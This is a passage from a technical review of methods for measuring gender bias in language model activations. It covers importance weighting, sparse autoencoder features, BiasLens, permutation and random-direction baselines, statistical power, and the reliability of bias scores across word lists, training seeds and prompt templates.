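with words such as "he" and "king" in the first sum and "she" and "queen" in the second. Because of the absolute values, a neuron that suppresses "he" can get the same score as one that promotes it. The method also passes the altered activations straight to the output step and skips the layers in between, so it misses neurons that influence pronouns through later layers. Using one averaged vector makes the search much cheaper, but the vector comes from the last layer, and the model never receives such an input in normal use.

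### Where importance weights go wrong

Choosing weights from the same sentences used to compute the bias score is circular and can inflate the score. Suppose a researcher records 4,096 units with no real gender difference, so that each unit's average gap is noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average absolute gap across all units is 0.8. If the researcher keeps only the ten units with the largest absolute gaps, the average rises to about 3.3, assuming that the units vary independently. On new sentences, the average for those ten units would fall back to 0.8. Choosing the weights on one set of sentences and computing the score on another avoids this inflation.

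A unit's importance also depends on which output is being measured. A unit may be essential for writing "her shift" but have no effect on how the model ranks a résumé. *Micro-experiment*, an informal blog post, traced which features in the model Gemma-2-2B led it to continue "Mary was a young" with "woman" and "John was a young" with "man". Gender features supplied 73.8% of the activation behind "woman", counting the larger contributions, but only 28.8% of that behind "man". A researcher who took weights from "man" alone would therefore give gender features much less importance than one who took them from "woman". Steering the female-related features at a strength of −0.1 changed "woman" to "man", whereas steering the male-related features at −1.0 did not produce a female word. The author suggests that the model treats male as the default, which is plausible, but two prompts are very little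 evidence.

When units are correlated, their importance scores depend on the method used. Suppose two units both encode the pronoun, and the output depends only on the larger of their two activations. If the activations are equal, switching off either unit changes nothing, so both score as unimportant under single-unit ablation, even though switching off both would remove the pronoun's effect. A probe with the usual penalty on large coefficients would split the weight between them, so each would look half as important as a single unit encoding the same information. Ablating groups of units helps if the researcher has some idea which units belong together.

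Importance rankings may also be unstable, since a small change to the prompts or the model can reorder the units. Averaging importance over many prompts should reduce this instability, but it can hide differences between occupations.

### How many units carry gender

Choosing weights would be easy if only one or two units encoded gender. In *The Birth of Bias*, Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) found something close to this in a small LSTM, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time. They trained it three times on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia and trained probes on its input embeddings for 82 word pairs such as "son" and "daughter". A probe using a single "gender unit" reached about 90% accuracy, and one using every unit reached about 93%. They tested on a fifth of the words, about 33, so the difference is about one word. From the second pass through the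 training text onwards, a probe using only the gender unit outperformed one using all the other units combined.

The main gender unit kept changing until the model was about 30% of the way through its first pass through the training data, after which it stayed the same. Weights computed for one stage of training may therefore not suit an earlier one.

The gender unit mainly separated female words from all others, while the remaining units mainly identified male words. A score based only on the gender unit would therefore detect female associations better than male ones. In line with this, a first round of removing gender from the embeddings reduced the female lean of some occupation words but slightly increased the male lean of others.

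Transformers seem to spread gender across more units. In the thesis, van der Wal repeated the probe experiment on BERT and on Pythia-70M, a small open model that generates text, and found no single unit that outperformed the rest. High accuracy required up to 10% of the units, or between 50 and 80. The comparison is rough because the models differ in vocabulary, training data and word lists. It also covers only input embeddings, which are fixed for each word. It is still unknown how concentrated gender is in the hidden states that most gender scores use.

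### Attention heads in search models

Researchers can also measure the importance of larger parts of a network. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, studied five models that turn a search query and a document into one vector each and rank documents by the dot product. They used 118 queries for which gender should not matter, with documents in male, female and neutral versions. They traced the differences in ranking scores to the input embeddings of the gendered words by patching.

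They then used path patching, which changes the signal along one route through the network instead of everything downstream of a component. In the two models they present in detail, a few attention heads in the last two layers accounted for most of the difference. The same heads appeared whether they compared male with female, male with neutral or female with neutral documents. In a third model, MiniLM, the effect was spread over more heads.

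Replacing the outputs of these heads with their averages reduced the score differences overall, so the heads contribute to them. But in comparisons with neutral documents, the largest gaps did not shrink. In many of those cases, the neutral document ranked higher at least partly because its neutral word also appeared in the query, such as "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?". The heads also attended more to words that matched the query when the document was relevant, so they seem to handle both gender and word matching.

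Giving these heads a large importance weight would therefore not make a score more specific to gender, and could add a confound. The patching results also don't show which gender benefits, because Chen and colleagues always measured the change from the lower-scoring document to the higher-scoring one, regardless of which gender scored higher.

### Sparse autoencoder features

When one component does several jobs, a researcher can try to split its activations into more specific parts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few active features out of many:

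x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + constant + error

Each v is a feature's fixed direction, and each f is that feature's strength for the current input, which is zero for most features. One can then compute a gender score by comparing the values of f between groups and weighting each feature by its effect on an output.

Marks and colleagues tested whether weighting features by importance separates gender from occupation. They trained classifiers to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They used integrated gradients to find the features that mattered to each classifier, 67 in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2-2B. After inspecting these by hand, they judged 55 and 43 of them, respectively, irrelevant to occupation and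 set those to zero. One of the zeroed features promotes language associated with women in women's biographies.

The table gives the percentage of test biographies in which the prediction matched the person's occupation, and the percentage in which it matched their gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Pythia: occupation | Pythia: gender | Gemma: occupation | Gemma: gender |
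| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| Irrelevant features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
| Same number of neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 84.3 |

Removing randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the choice of features mattered. Removing neurons worked less well than removing the hand-picked features, even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced biographies to help select only the neurons. The neurons most involved in gender were also useful for recognising occupations.

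This is good evidence that feature weights can separate gender from occupation where weights on single units cannot. However, the test removed only 55 neurons, which may have been too few for an entirely fair comparison. In a separate test on grammar, explaining about half of Pythia's performance took around 1,500 neurons but only 100 features. The paper uses "neuron" to mean any coordinate of a hidden state, as well as the neurons inside the feed-forward networks.

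A score built on features misses any gender information in the error term, even though that information affects the network. In the grammar test, leaving out the errors for the hidden states severely disrupted both models.

### BiasLens

BiasLens, which Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, introduced, computes a bias score from sparse autoencoder features without any labelled test sentences. To measure gender bias for "doctor", it works as follows:

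1. GPT-4o writes 150 short sentences about doctors, and a web corpus supplies 150 unrelated ones.
2. A probe at each layer learns to tell the two sets apart from the last token's hidden state. Its coefficients, scaled to length 1, give a "doctor" direction for that layer.
3. The model reads a neutral prompt such as "Identified as". At every layer, the method pushes the hidden state along the "doctor" direction until the probe is more than 99.9% sure that the text concerns doctors.
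4. A sparse autoencoder converts the final layer's activations into features, once with the pushing and once without. Both feature vectors are scaled to a standard size and subtracted, which leaves a vector C(doctor) of the features that changed.
5. The same steps for "male" and "female" give C(male) and C(female).

The score is the difference between two cosines:

bias = |cos(C(doctor), C(male)) − cos(C(doctor), C(female))|

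The weights here are again implicit, since the features that change most have the most influence on the cosines. In a case study on the concept "food", only about 15% of the features active after the pushing were related to food. Subtracting the original features moved the relevant ones up the ranking, which supports step 4.

In step 2, a probe could separate the sentences about doctors from the others by style alone, because the sentences about doctors are very short and come from GPT-4o, while the others come from the web. Gao and colleagues take the probes' average accuracy of over 99% as a sign that the directions are meaningful, but style could produce the same accuracy. All the directions would then share a component unrelated to doctors or gender, which would raise both cosines and could hide the difference between them.

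The abstract reports rank correlations above 0.85 with established bias measures. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put items in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Only four of the 18 correlations in the results exceed 0.85, and all four come from sentiment tests, which measure whether a model links review subjects such as food or acting more with praise or with criticism. Each of those tests ranks just six subjects.

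With six items, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94, as happened in Gemma-2-2B, where BiasLens and a measure of classification errors disagreed only on the order of comedy and service. Two random orderings would produce a correlation of 0.886 or more, in either direction, 3.3% of the time. Five of the 12 sentiment correlations are that strong, so some relationship is likely, but one of the five is negative. In Llama-3.1-8B, BiasLens agreed perfectly with one output measure (1.00) but gave nearly the opposite order to another (−0.94). A correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.97. Six items can support the claim that BiasLens sometimes ranks concepts as a particular output measure does, but they are too few to show that it can replace output measures in general.

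For gender, Gao and colleagues compared BiasLens with the sentence association test SEAT on 40 occupations and found correlations of 0.79, 0.73 and 0.42 in the three models. But they kept only occupations with a significant SEAT result, and their test counted only male associations as significant, which left 15 to 19 occupations per model. This excluded nurse and receptionist, which had some of the strongest associations. In Gemma-2-2B, BiasLens rates nurse as less gender-biased (0.24) than accountant (0.30), while SEAT finds a clear female lean for nurse and almost none for accountant.

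The Llama results for gender are even harder to interpret. Across all 40 occupations, the BiasLens score is always 0, 0.0039 (1/256) or 0.0078 (2/256). Steps of that size suggest rounding in low-precision arithmetic, so the score may not have detected any difference between "male" and "female". A large shared component such as style would explain why the two cosines were nearly equal.

### Neurons or learned features

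Researchers disagree about whether they need learned features. The standard case for them, given by Anthropic (2023), is that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If so, weighting one neuron would weight several concepts at once.

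In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in Inception v1 mainly to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. When the architecture was later improved, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job.

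Two later studies support parts of this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, but adds "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse (few matter for any one token) and predictable (one can predict when they fire from a short description).

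However, a sparse model can still use many neurons for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token to stay within 2.9% of their normal loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share they had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Other critics doubt the argument as a whole. Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

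The case for using neurons in gender scores is stronger than it was a year ago, but only for neurons inside feed-forward networks. Many gender scores use single coordinates of a hidden state, and the evidence doesn't justify reading meaning into those. Neurons have the practical advantage of belonging to the network itself, whereas features depend on how somebody trained the autoencoder. But features did clearly better in the occupation experiment, which is the most direct test so far of whether either kind of unit can separate gender from something else. Repeating the experiment with feed-forward neurons, and allowing more than 55 of them, would be a fairer comparison.

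If Cammarata is right about poles, the usual way of computing gaps also needs a correction. When a neuron adds "her" when positive and something unrelated when negative, averaging over both signs mixes the two effects. The researcher would have to compute separate gaps for positive and negative activations and give each its own weight.

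## Testing a score against chance

Most activation scores are above zero even when a network's activations don't depend on gender, so a researcher has to know what score chance alone would produce. Chance affects the score through the choice of sentences, since another equally good set would give a somewhat different score.

### Why distances come out too large

Suppose a researcher records 4,096 units for 100 minimal pairs, and gender has no effect on any unit's average. The gap between the "she" and "he" versions still varies from pair to pair, say with a standard deviation of 1, so each unit's average gap has a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1. Positive and negative gaps are equally common, but a distance squares them before adding them up:

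√(4,096 × 0.1²) = 6.4

The measured distance is about 6.4 when the true distance is 0. A real gap of 1 in one unit would raise it only to about 6.5. With 400 pairs, the distance expected by chance would be 3.2, so a study with fewer sentences will tend to report a larger distance for the same network.

A linear probe with 4,096 weights, trained on 200 sentences, can nearly always separate two groups of them perfectly, even if the researcher assigned the labels at random. Its accuracy is therefore meaningful only when measured on sentences it wasn't trained on.

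### Split-half estimates

Neuroscientists met this problem when they compared patterns of brain activity. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, describe a remedy that uses independent parts of the data. For minimal pairs and two halves, it works as follows:

1. Split the pairs at random into two halves.
2. In each half, average the "she" minus "he" gaps for every unit.
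3. Multiply each unit's gap in one half by its gap in the other, and add up the products.

The result estimates the squared distance. Each measured gap is the true gap plus noise, and the noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other. The product of the two noises therefore averages zero, which leaves the square of the true gap. When the true distance is zero, such estimates spread symmetrically around zero, as Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) note in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*. Some estimates will therefore be negative, even though a true squared distance cannot be. Replacing them with zero would bring the bias back.

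In the four-pair example, the ordinary squared distance is 2. There are three ways to split the pairs into halves, which give estimates of 2, −2 and −6, an average of −2. The four pairs are therefore no evidence of a distance. The −6 comes from putting nurse and teacher in one half and electrician and programmer in the other, because unit B's gap is then +2 in one half and −2 in the other. With more sentences, it is better to give both halves the same mix of occupations.

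Hai and Li show how large the estimation bias can be. They measured separation, the distance between two groups' averages relative to the spread within the groups. On simulated data with 768 dimensions, 300 samples and a true separation of 0, the ordinary estimate was 3.24 and the split-data estimate was 0.50.

### Shuffling gender labels

A permutation test breaks the link between activations and gender and measures what scores remain. For minimal pairs, the steps are:

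1. Compute the score with the real labels.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and on heads swap its "he" and "she" labels. The activations stay as they are.
3. Compute the score again in exactly the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and count the shuffled scores that are at least as large as the real one.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in research on the insides of networks, gives this formula. Adding 1 keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen threshold. It also prevents 20 shuffles from giving a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048.

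Having few pairs also limits how low p can go. Four pairs allow only 2⁴ = 16 patterns of swaps. Unit A's gap is 1 in every pair, so only swapping none or all of the pairs gives an average gap of size 1, and p is 2/16, or 0.125, the lowest value possible with four pairs. Unit C has the same average gap, but 10 of the 16 patterns give one at least as large, so p is 0.63. No unit can reach p < 0.05 with fewer than six pairs. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) had a similar limit with seven directions in groups of two and five, where the labels can be assigned in only 21 ways and p could not fall below 0.048.

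Swapping gender labels within pairs matters because a free shuffle could label both nurse sentences "she". The shuffled scores would then include differences between occupations, which the real comparison excludes, and a small but consistent gap would be harder to detect.

Some scores can't be tested this way. Swapping "he" and "she" doesn't change the average absolute gap within pairs, which was 1.83 in the example, so every shuffle gives 1.83 and p is always 1. A better baseline for this score is a set of pairs that differ in something other than gender, such as "works nights" and "works late". To test unit B's response to stereotypes, the researcher would have to shuffle the occupation labels.

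The items a researcher shuffles should also be independent of one another. In May and colleagues' test of the association between women and incompetence, averaged word vectors gave an effect size of 1.62 for single words and 0.79 for the same words in sentence templates. Only the smaller effect stayed significant after correction for the number of tests, probably because each name appeared in several sentences, which gave the test more items. But "This is Katie" and "Katie is here" are hardly independent evidence about women's names. Shuffling names while keeping each name's sentences together would avoid this problem.

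If the score comes from a probe, the researcher has to retrain the probe each time the labels are shuffled. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) keeps the hidden states fixed, shuffles the labels and reruns the whole procedure on the same 20 train-test splits. If the researcher used the real labels to choose a layer, they also have to repeat that choice with each set of shuffled labels.

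Permutation tests do not control for confounds. With enough sentences, the gap of 2.4 in the hospital example would be highly significant even though topic is the reason for it, because the gender labels really are related to the unit's activation.

### Random directions

A researcher can compare a gender direction with random ones. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a fixed vector and a random direction averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.05 between "nurse" and the gender direction would be about three standard deviations from zero.

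A gender direction can easily score higher than random directions, because hidden states vary mostly along a small number of directions. Any direction computed from real sentences will probably lie close to those few, whether the sentences differ in gender or in punctuation.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured how much the choice of baseline matters. The paper used 128 pairs of examples to compute a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with whatever the user believes. Adding this direction to the hidden states shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 on average. The paper then tested 320 directions of each of three other kinds, scaled so that all of them disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts about equally.

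| Comparison directions | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction | Effect that 5% of them exceeded | Number that beat the real direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within the eight main directions of the activations | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| From the same pairs, with labels swapped at random | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

A quarter of the directions from swapped labels had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, and the four that scored higher than it had cosines above 0.8. If the differences within pairs lie near one line, adding them with random signs gives a short vector near that line, and rescaling makes it as long as the real one. Using more pairs doesn't solve this. Gender directions probably behave the same way, since "she" and "he" are likely to differ similarly in every sentence. Testing the length of the average difference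 before rescaling avoids the problem, because random signs make the average short.

Comparison with random directions can also overturn a finding. *CogBias* (2026) computed directions for cognitive biases in language models and used them to reduce those biases. In eight combinations of direction and model, 100 random directions reduced the bias scores about as much. In the case with the largest difference, the score fell by 0.116 with the computed direction and by 0.087 with random ones (p = 0.187). Disturbing the activations in any direction may therefore have been enough to lower the scores, although a test with 50 samples per type of bias could easily miss a moderate advantage for the computed directions. Bouchouchi and colleagues also used random directions as a baseline in their work on gender.

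Another baseline is a network with random parameters, which Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used this baseline to test probes that predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. The probes did clearly better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better at any layer than probes on the same layer of 100 copies of BERT with random parameters. A random network's activations still carry information about which words are in the input, such as "awful". The baseline therefore suits claims about what a network learned in training, but it is too strict for the claim that the information is present.

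### Testing many layers

With a significance threshold of 0.05, testing 32 layers produces 1.6 false positives on average if no layer has a real effect. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 81%. Testing 4,096 units separately would produce about 205 false positives on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0016 for 32 layers. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), a study of bias in models' decisions, applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to 330 tests.

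Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. A permutation test can account for this similarity. For each shuffle, the researcher computes the score at every layer and keeps the largest. The researcher then compares the largest score from the real data with the largest scores from the shuffles. This also corrects for reporting only the best layer. The scores need a common scale, however, because hidden states often have larger norms in later layers.

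Strict thresholds require many shuffles, and a threshold of 0.0016 requires at least 639. Luo and colleagues found that their first run, with 100 directions of each kind, could not have passed their threshold whatever the result.

*Augmenting Bias Detection in LLMs Using Topological Data Analysis* (2025) computes a bias score for each attention head and multiplies it by 1 − p. This multiplication shrinks unreliable scores but doesn't correct for the number of heads. In a model with 1,024 heads and no bias, about 51 heads would have p < 0.05 and keep at least 95% of their score.

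### How much gender a probe can detect

Tests can also miss gender information that is there. Hai and Li studied when this happens in six models (four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct). They tested four attributes: gender, race, religion and age. For each attribute, they wrote 340 minimal pairs from templates such as "The man works as a …" and "The woman works as a …", and 680 neutral sentences that used "person" or "individual" instead. They averaged the middle layer's hidden states over all tokens and trained linear probes on the averages.

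Hai and Li scored each probe by its AUC (area under the curve), which Agarwal also used to compare pooling rules. The AUC is the chance that the probe puts two random sentences, one from each group, in the right order. When every sentence contained a marker, the AUC was 1.000 for every model and attribute. Hai and Li then built sets of 300 sentences in which only 30% had a marker, and gave the neutral sentences random labels. The AUC dropped to between 0.67 and 0.73 for the same models.

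A short calculation explains most of the drop. Let a be the share of sentences with a marker, and suppose the probe separates marked sentences perfectly and places neutral ones in between. Draw one sentence from each group. With probability a(2 − a), at least one of the two has a marker and the probe ranks them correctly. Otherwise it has to guess. The AUC is therefore

0.5 + a(2 − a)/2

For a = 0.3 this gives 0.5 + (0.3 × 1.7)/2 = 0.755. The measured values are a little lower because the formula assumes the best possible probe, and the real probes learned from only 300 sentences. The typical AUC of more complex probes was slightly below that of the linear ones.

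The AUC in mixed text mostly reflects how many sentences contain a gender word. Comparing two models by their AUC makes little sense unless both processed text with the same share of gender words. Minimal pairs are no better for comparing models, because separations from about 8 to 40 all had an AUC of 1.000 in Hai and Li's data.

The formula also gives a detection limit. If a probe performs at chance, its AUC on n new sentences, half from each group, has a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n), which is 0.033 for 300 sentences. To be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, the AUC has to exceed 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.033, or 0.555. The formula reaches that value when a is about 0.055, so around 17 of the 300 sentences need a marker. With fewer, the AUC will usually not be significant even if the network encodes gender perfectly. With 17, it will be significant only about half the time.

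### Re-splitting the same sentences

Hai and Li then ran their whole procedure on pure noise to see how often it detected an effect that wasn't there. They used cross-validation, which trains a probe on four fifths of the sentences, tests it on the rest and rotates until every sentence has been tested. They repeated this with five random splits. Treating the five results as independent gave false positives in 22% to 32% of trials instead of 5%, and in 37% of trials in a deliberately faulty setup that also duplicated sentences.

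The five results are not independent because they come from the same sentences. Averaging them and using the standard deviation for a single test helped, but the rate was still 7% to 11%, since the probes within one split share most of their training data. Hai and Li therefore multiplied the standard deviation by 1.4, which brought the rate down to between 2% and 4%. With this adjustment, even the best possible probe needs a marker in about 12% of 300 sentences to have an 80% chance of detecting gender.

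Strong results remain significant after such adjustments. Every detection in the comparison of all-marked and 30%-marked text passed a Bonferroni correction. In a second experiment with nine shares of markers, 162 of 216 tests were significant. Of these, 159 remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and 109 after Bonferroni. Most of the results that the 1.4 adjustment had already removed came from sets with very few markers.

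### Layers, paraphrases and confounds

Hai and Li scanned all layers of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. When every sentence contained a marker, the choice of layer made almost no difference. When only 30% did, the last layer was never the best, and the best layer's AUC was 0.9 to 6.0 points higher. Layer 1 or 2 was best in five of the eight combinations of model and attribute, which makes sense if the probes mainly detect the gender word itself. Hai and Li recommend scanning the layers of each model. It is safest to do this on sentences kept apart from those used for the final AUC.

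Templates also exaggerate the separation between the groups. When a language model paraphrased the template sentences, the AUC for gender stayed at 0.984 or higher, but the separation fell from 10.4 to 5.3 in GPT-2 Small and from 8.3 to 2.8 in Qwen2.5-7B.

Hai and Li also added a confound by selecting training sentences so that gender was correlated with whether the sentence described a profession or a personality trait. They then tested the probe on balanced sentences. With a strong correlation (0.8), the AUC fell from 0.699 to 0.615, presumably because the probe had partly learned to recognise professions. The size of the drop is uncertain, because each figure comes from a single random selection and a weak correlation (0.2) gave a higher AUC than none. When every sentence had a marker, the confound had no visible effect. A probe that scores perfectly on minimal pairs may therefore still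 be misled by confounds in ordinary text.

### Gender words are not stereotypes

These probes were trained to distinguish "man" from "woman", so a high AUC shows that the network encodes stated gender, not that it encodes a stereotype.

Hai and Li tested for stereotypes more directly by applying the same gender probes to 160 neutral sentences about 16 occupations, nine of them male-dominated and seven female-dominated. The probes had not been trained on any neutral sentences, but they ranked these by the occupation's stereotype with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87. This suggests that the activations encode an association between occupations and gender.

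The evidence is weaker than the reported p-values (all below 0.00003) imply, because their calculation assumes the 160 sentences are independent. Ten sentences about nurses are closer to one observation than to ten. With 16 independent observations, the AUC of random guessing would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 instead of 0.046. An AUC of 0.87 would still be significant, but 0.69 would not.

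Probes trained directly on these neutral sentences reached an AUC of 1.000. That result is weak evidence about gender, because the same occupations appeared in the training and test sentences, so a probe could memorise each occupation's label.

### How many sentences a test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. Detecting an average gap in minimal pairs with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes roughly 7.85/d² pairs, where d is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps. If unit C's d of 0.31 were the true value, a researcher would need more than 80 pairs to reach that power.

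*Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) examines how many examples are needed to show bias in a model's outputs. It considers a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. Ethayarajh calculates that showing this gap with 95% confidence takes 11,903 examples, 3.8 times as many as in WinoBias, the largest suitable test set at the time. That figure comes from a very cautious bound. A standard test would have 80% power with about 3,100 examples, and WinoBias has 3,160. Smaller gaps do need a larger test set, since detecting a gap of 2 points takes about six times as many examples as detecting a gap of 5.

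*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) uses this relationship to measure bias. A classifier counts as less biased if a test would need more examples to detect its unequal error rates.

### Reporting a null result

Ethayarajh recommends reporting a confidence interval instead of calling a system biased or unbiased. This advice also applies to activation scores, especially when a small study detects no bias.

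Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 100 new sentences, 10 of which contain a gender word, and gets an AUC of 0.55. The standard deviation is about 0.058, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.44 to 0.66. A network that encodes gender perfectly would score about 0.595 on such text on average. The interval contains both that value and the chance score of 0.5, so the result is compatible with perfect encoding and with none. Hai and Li would call this test underpowered, and the researcher should not describe the network as unbiased. The report should give the number of sentences, the share that contain a gender word, the interval and the smallest effect that the test had a good chance of detecting.

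An AUC of 0.51 on 1,000 new sentences, 30% of them with a gender word, would be much more informative. The interval would run from about 0.47 to 0.55, far below the 0.755 that the formula predicts for well-separated groups. The researcher could conclude that this kind of probe finds no clear trace of gender words at this layer. Another layer might still encode them, and the network might still associate "nurse" with women.

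## Repeating the measurement with other reasonable choices

A significance test shows whether a score exceeds chance for one set of choices. Another researcher could reasonably use different gendered words, different sentence templates or the next layer, and get a different score from the same network. A score is reliable to the extent that differences in it reflect real differences between networks or words rather than accidents of measurement. Bommasani and Liang point out that there is no standard for the evidence a bias measure needs before people can trust it, but reliability is an obvious thing to check.

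### Four kinds of reliability

Van der Wal adapts four kinds of reliability from psychological testing to language models. The examples in the table apply them to activation scores.

| Kind | What varies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inter-rater | The people who judge the material | Do annotators agree on which occupations are stereotyped? |
| Internal consistency | The items within one score | Does each sentence template give a similar score? |
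| Parallel forms | Complete versions of the test | Do two word lists, or two wordings of a prompt, give similar scores? |
| Test-retest | The occasion | Do networks trained from different random seeds get similar scores? |

Rerunning the script doesn't test reliability, because a network's activations for a sentence are always the same, whereas a person may answer the same questionnaire differently a month later. A more informative retest is to train the network again from another random seed, which changes its starting parameters and the order of its training data, but this is practical only for fairly small models. As an easier check, van der Wal suggests comparing copies of a model saved at 99% and 100% of training, since its biases should hardly change in between.

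### Word lists

Most research on word lists dates from the time of static word embeddings. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) showed that scores depended heavily on which pair of gendered words the researcher chose, such as "she" and "he", and on whether the other words were singular or plural.

*Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on bias. In one test, it compared romance reviews with reviews of history and biography by measuring how close female words lay to unpleasant words, using six published lists of female words. Some lists showed no clear difference between the genres and others showed a large one, so the conclusion could depend on the choice of list. The lists differed in content as well as length. One included "mother" and "daughter", another "nun" and "businesswoman", and a third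 "nanny" and "socialite". Using a list that contains "nanny" to test for occupational stereotypes would be circular, because the word already carries such a stereotype.

How the words are paired can also matter. With pairs such as "man" and "woman", the difference vectors varied mainly along a single line, which justifies using the first principal component as a gender direction. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the same words into other pairs, no single line dominated. Computing the direction by subtracting the average male vector from the average female vector avoids this problem, because the averages don't depend on the pairing.

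*[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) later reproduced most of these results. Testing several lists is just as easy with a modern language model, and Antoniak and Mimno expected their findings to extend to contextual models.

### Training seeds and scoring rules

*Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021) trained 192 sets of static embeddings, using 32 random seeds for each combination of three text collections and two algorithms. It used three rules to score words against 23 pairs of male and female words. One rule subtracts a word's cosine with the female word from its cosine with the male word. Another measures the word's position along the line between the male and female words, without scaling the word's vector to length 1. The third counts how many of the word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male or female.

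Scores were mostly consistent across random seeds. For most words, the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated scores match perfectly, was above 0.6. Scores for rare words were less consistent. Agreement between the three rules was low, although Du and colleagues also report correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 between the rules' scores for words.

These results are less contradictory than they look. The intraclass correlation falls when two rules use different scales, even if they order the words identically. If one rule's scores were always ten times the other's, the ordinary correlation would be 1 but the intraclass correlation only 0.2. For individual words, Du and colleagues also tested whether the rules agreed about which gender pairs gave high scores. The rules could disagree about that and still agree about which words lean female. The three rules may therefore agree better on the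 order of words than the paper's conclusion suggests.

Later models seem less stable across seeds. Van der Wal reports that D'Amour's and Aribandi's teams both found low consistency in BERT's gender bias. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues found the same in 2025 for Pythia models on CrowS-Pairs, a test that compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotyped and non-stereotyped sentences. The scores may be unreliable, or retraining may produce networks with different biases. Measuring every network with two independent sets of sentences would help distinguish these explanations. If both sets rank the networks in the same order, the networks differ in whatever the score measures.

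### Templates and prompts

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded the templates of four bias tests without changing their essential meaning. All four tests measure the outputs of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. In a fill-in-the-blank test, they measured the share of positive traits that the model linked more strongly with male words than with female ones. The share was 22% with the template "[person] is [trait]". It rose to 67% when they replaced "is" with "was", and fell to 6% when they replaced it with "can be described as".

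In a test of sentiment, 13 of 40 rewritten templates led to a different conclusion from the original, but this count overstates the disagreement. Nine of the 13 went from a significant male advantage to no significant difference, which a small change near the threshold can cause. Only one reversed direction, and 28 of the 40 rewritten templates still showed a significant male advantage. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022), which covered more models and more varied rewording, reports findings consistent with those of Seshadri and colleagues.

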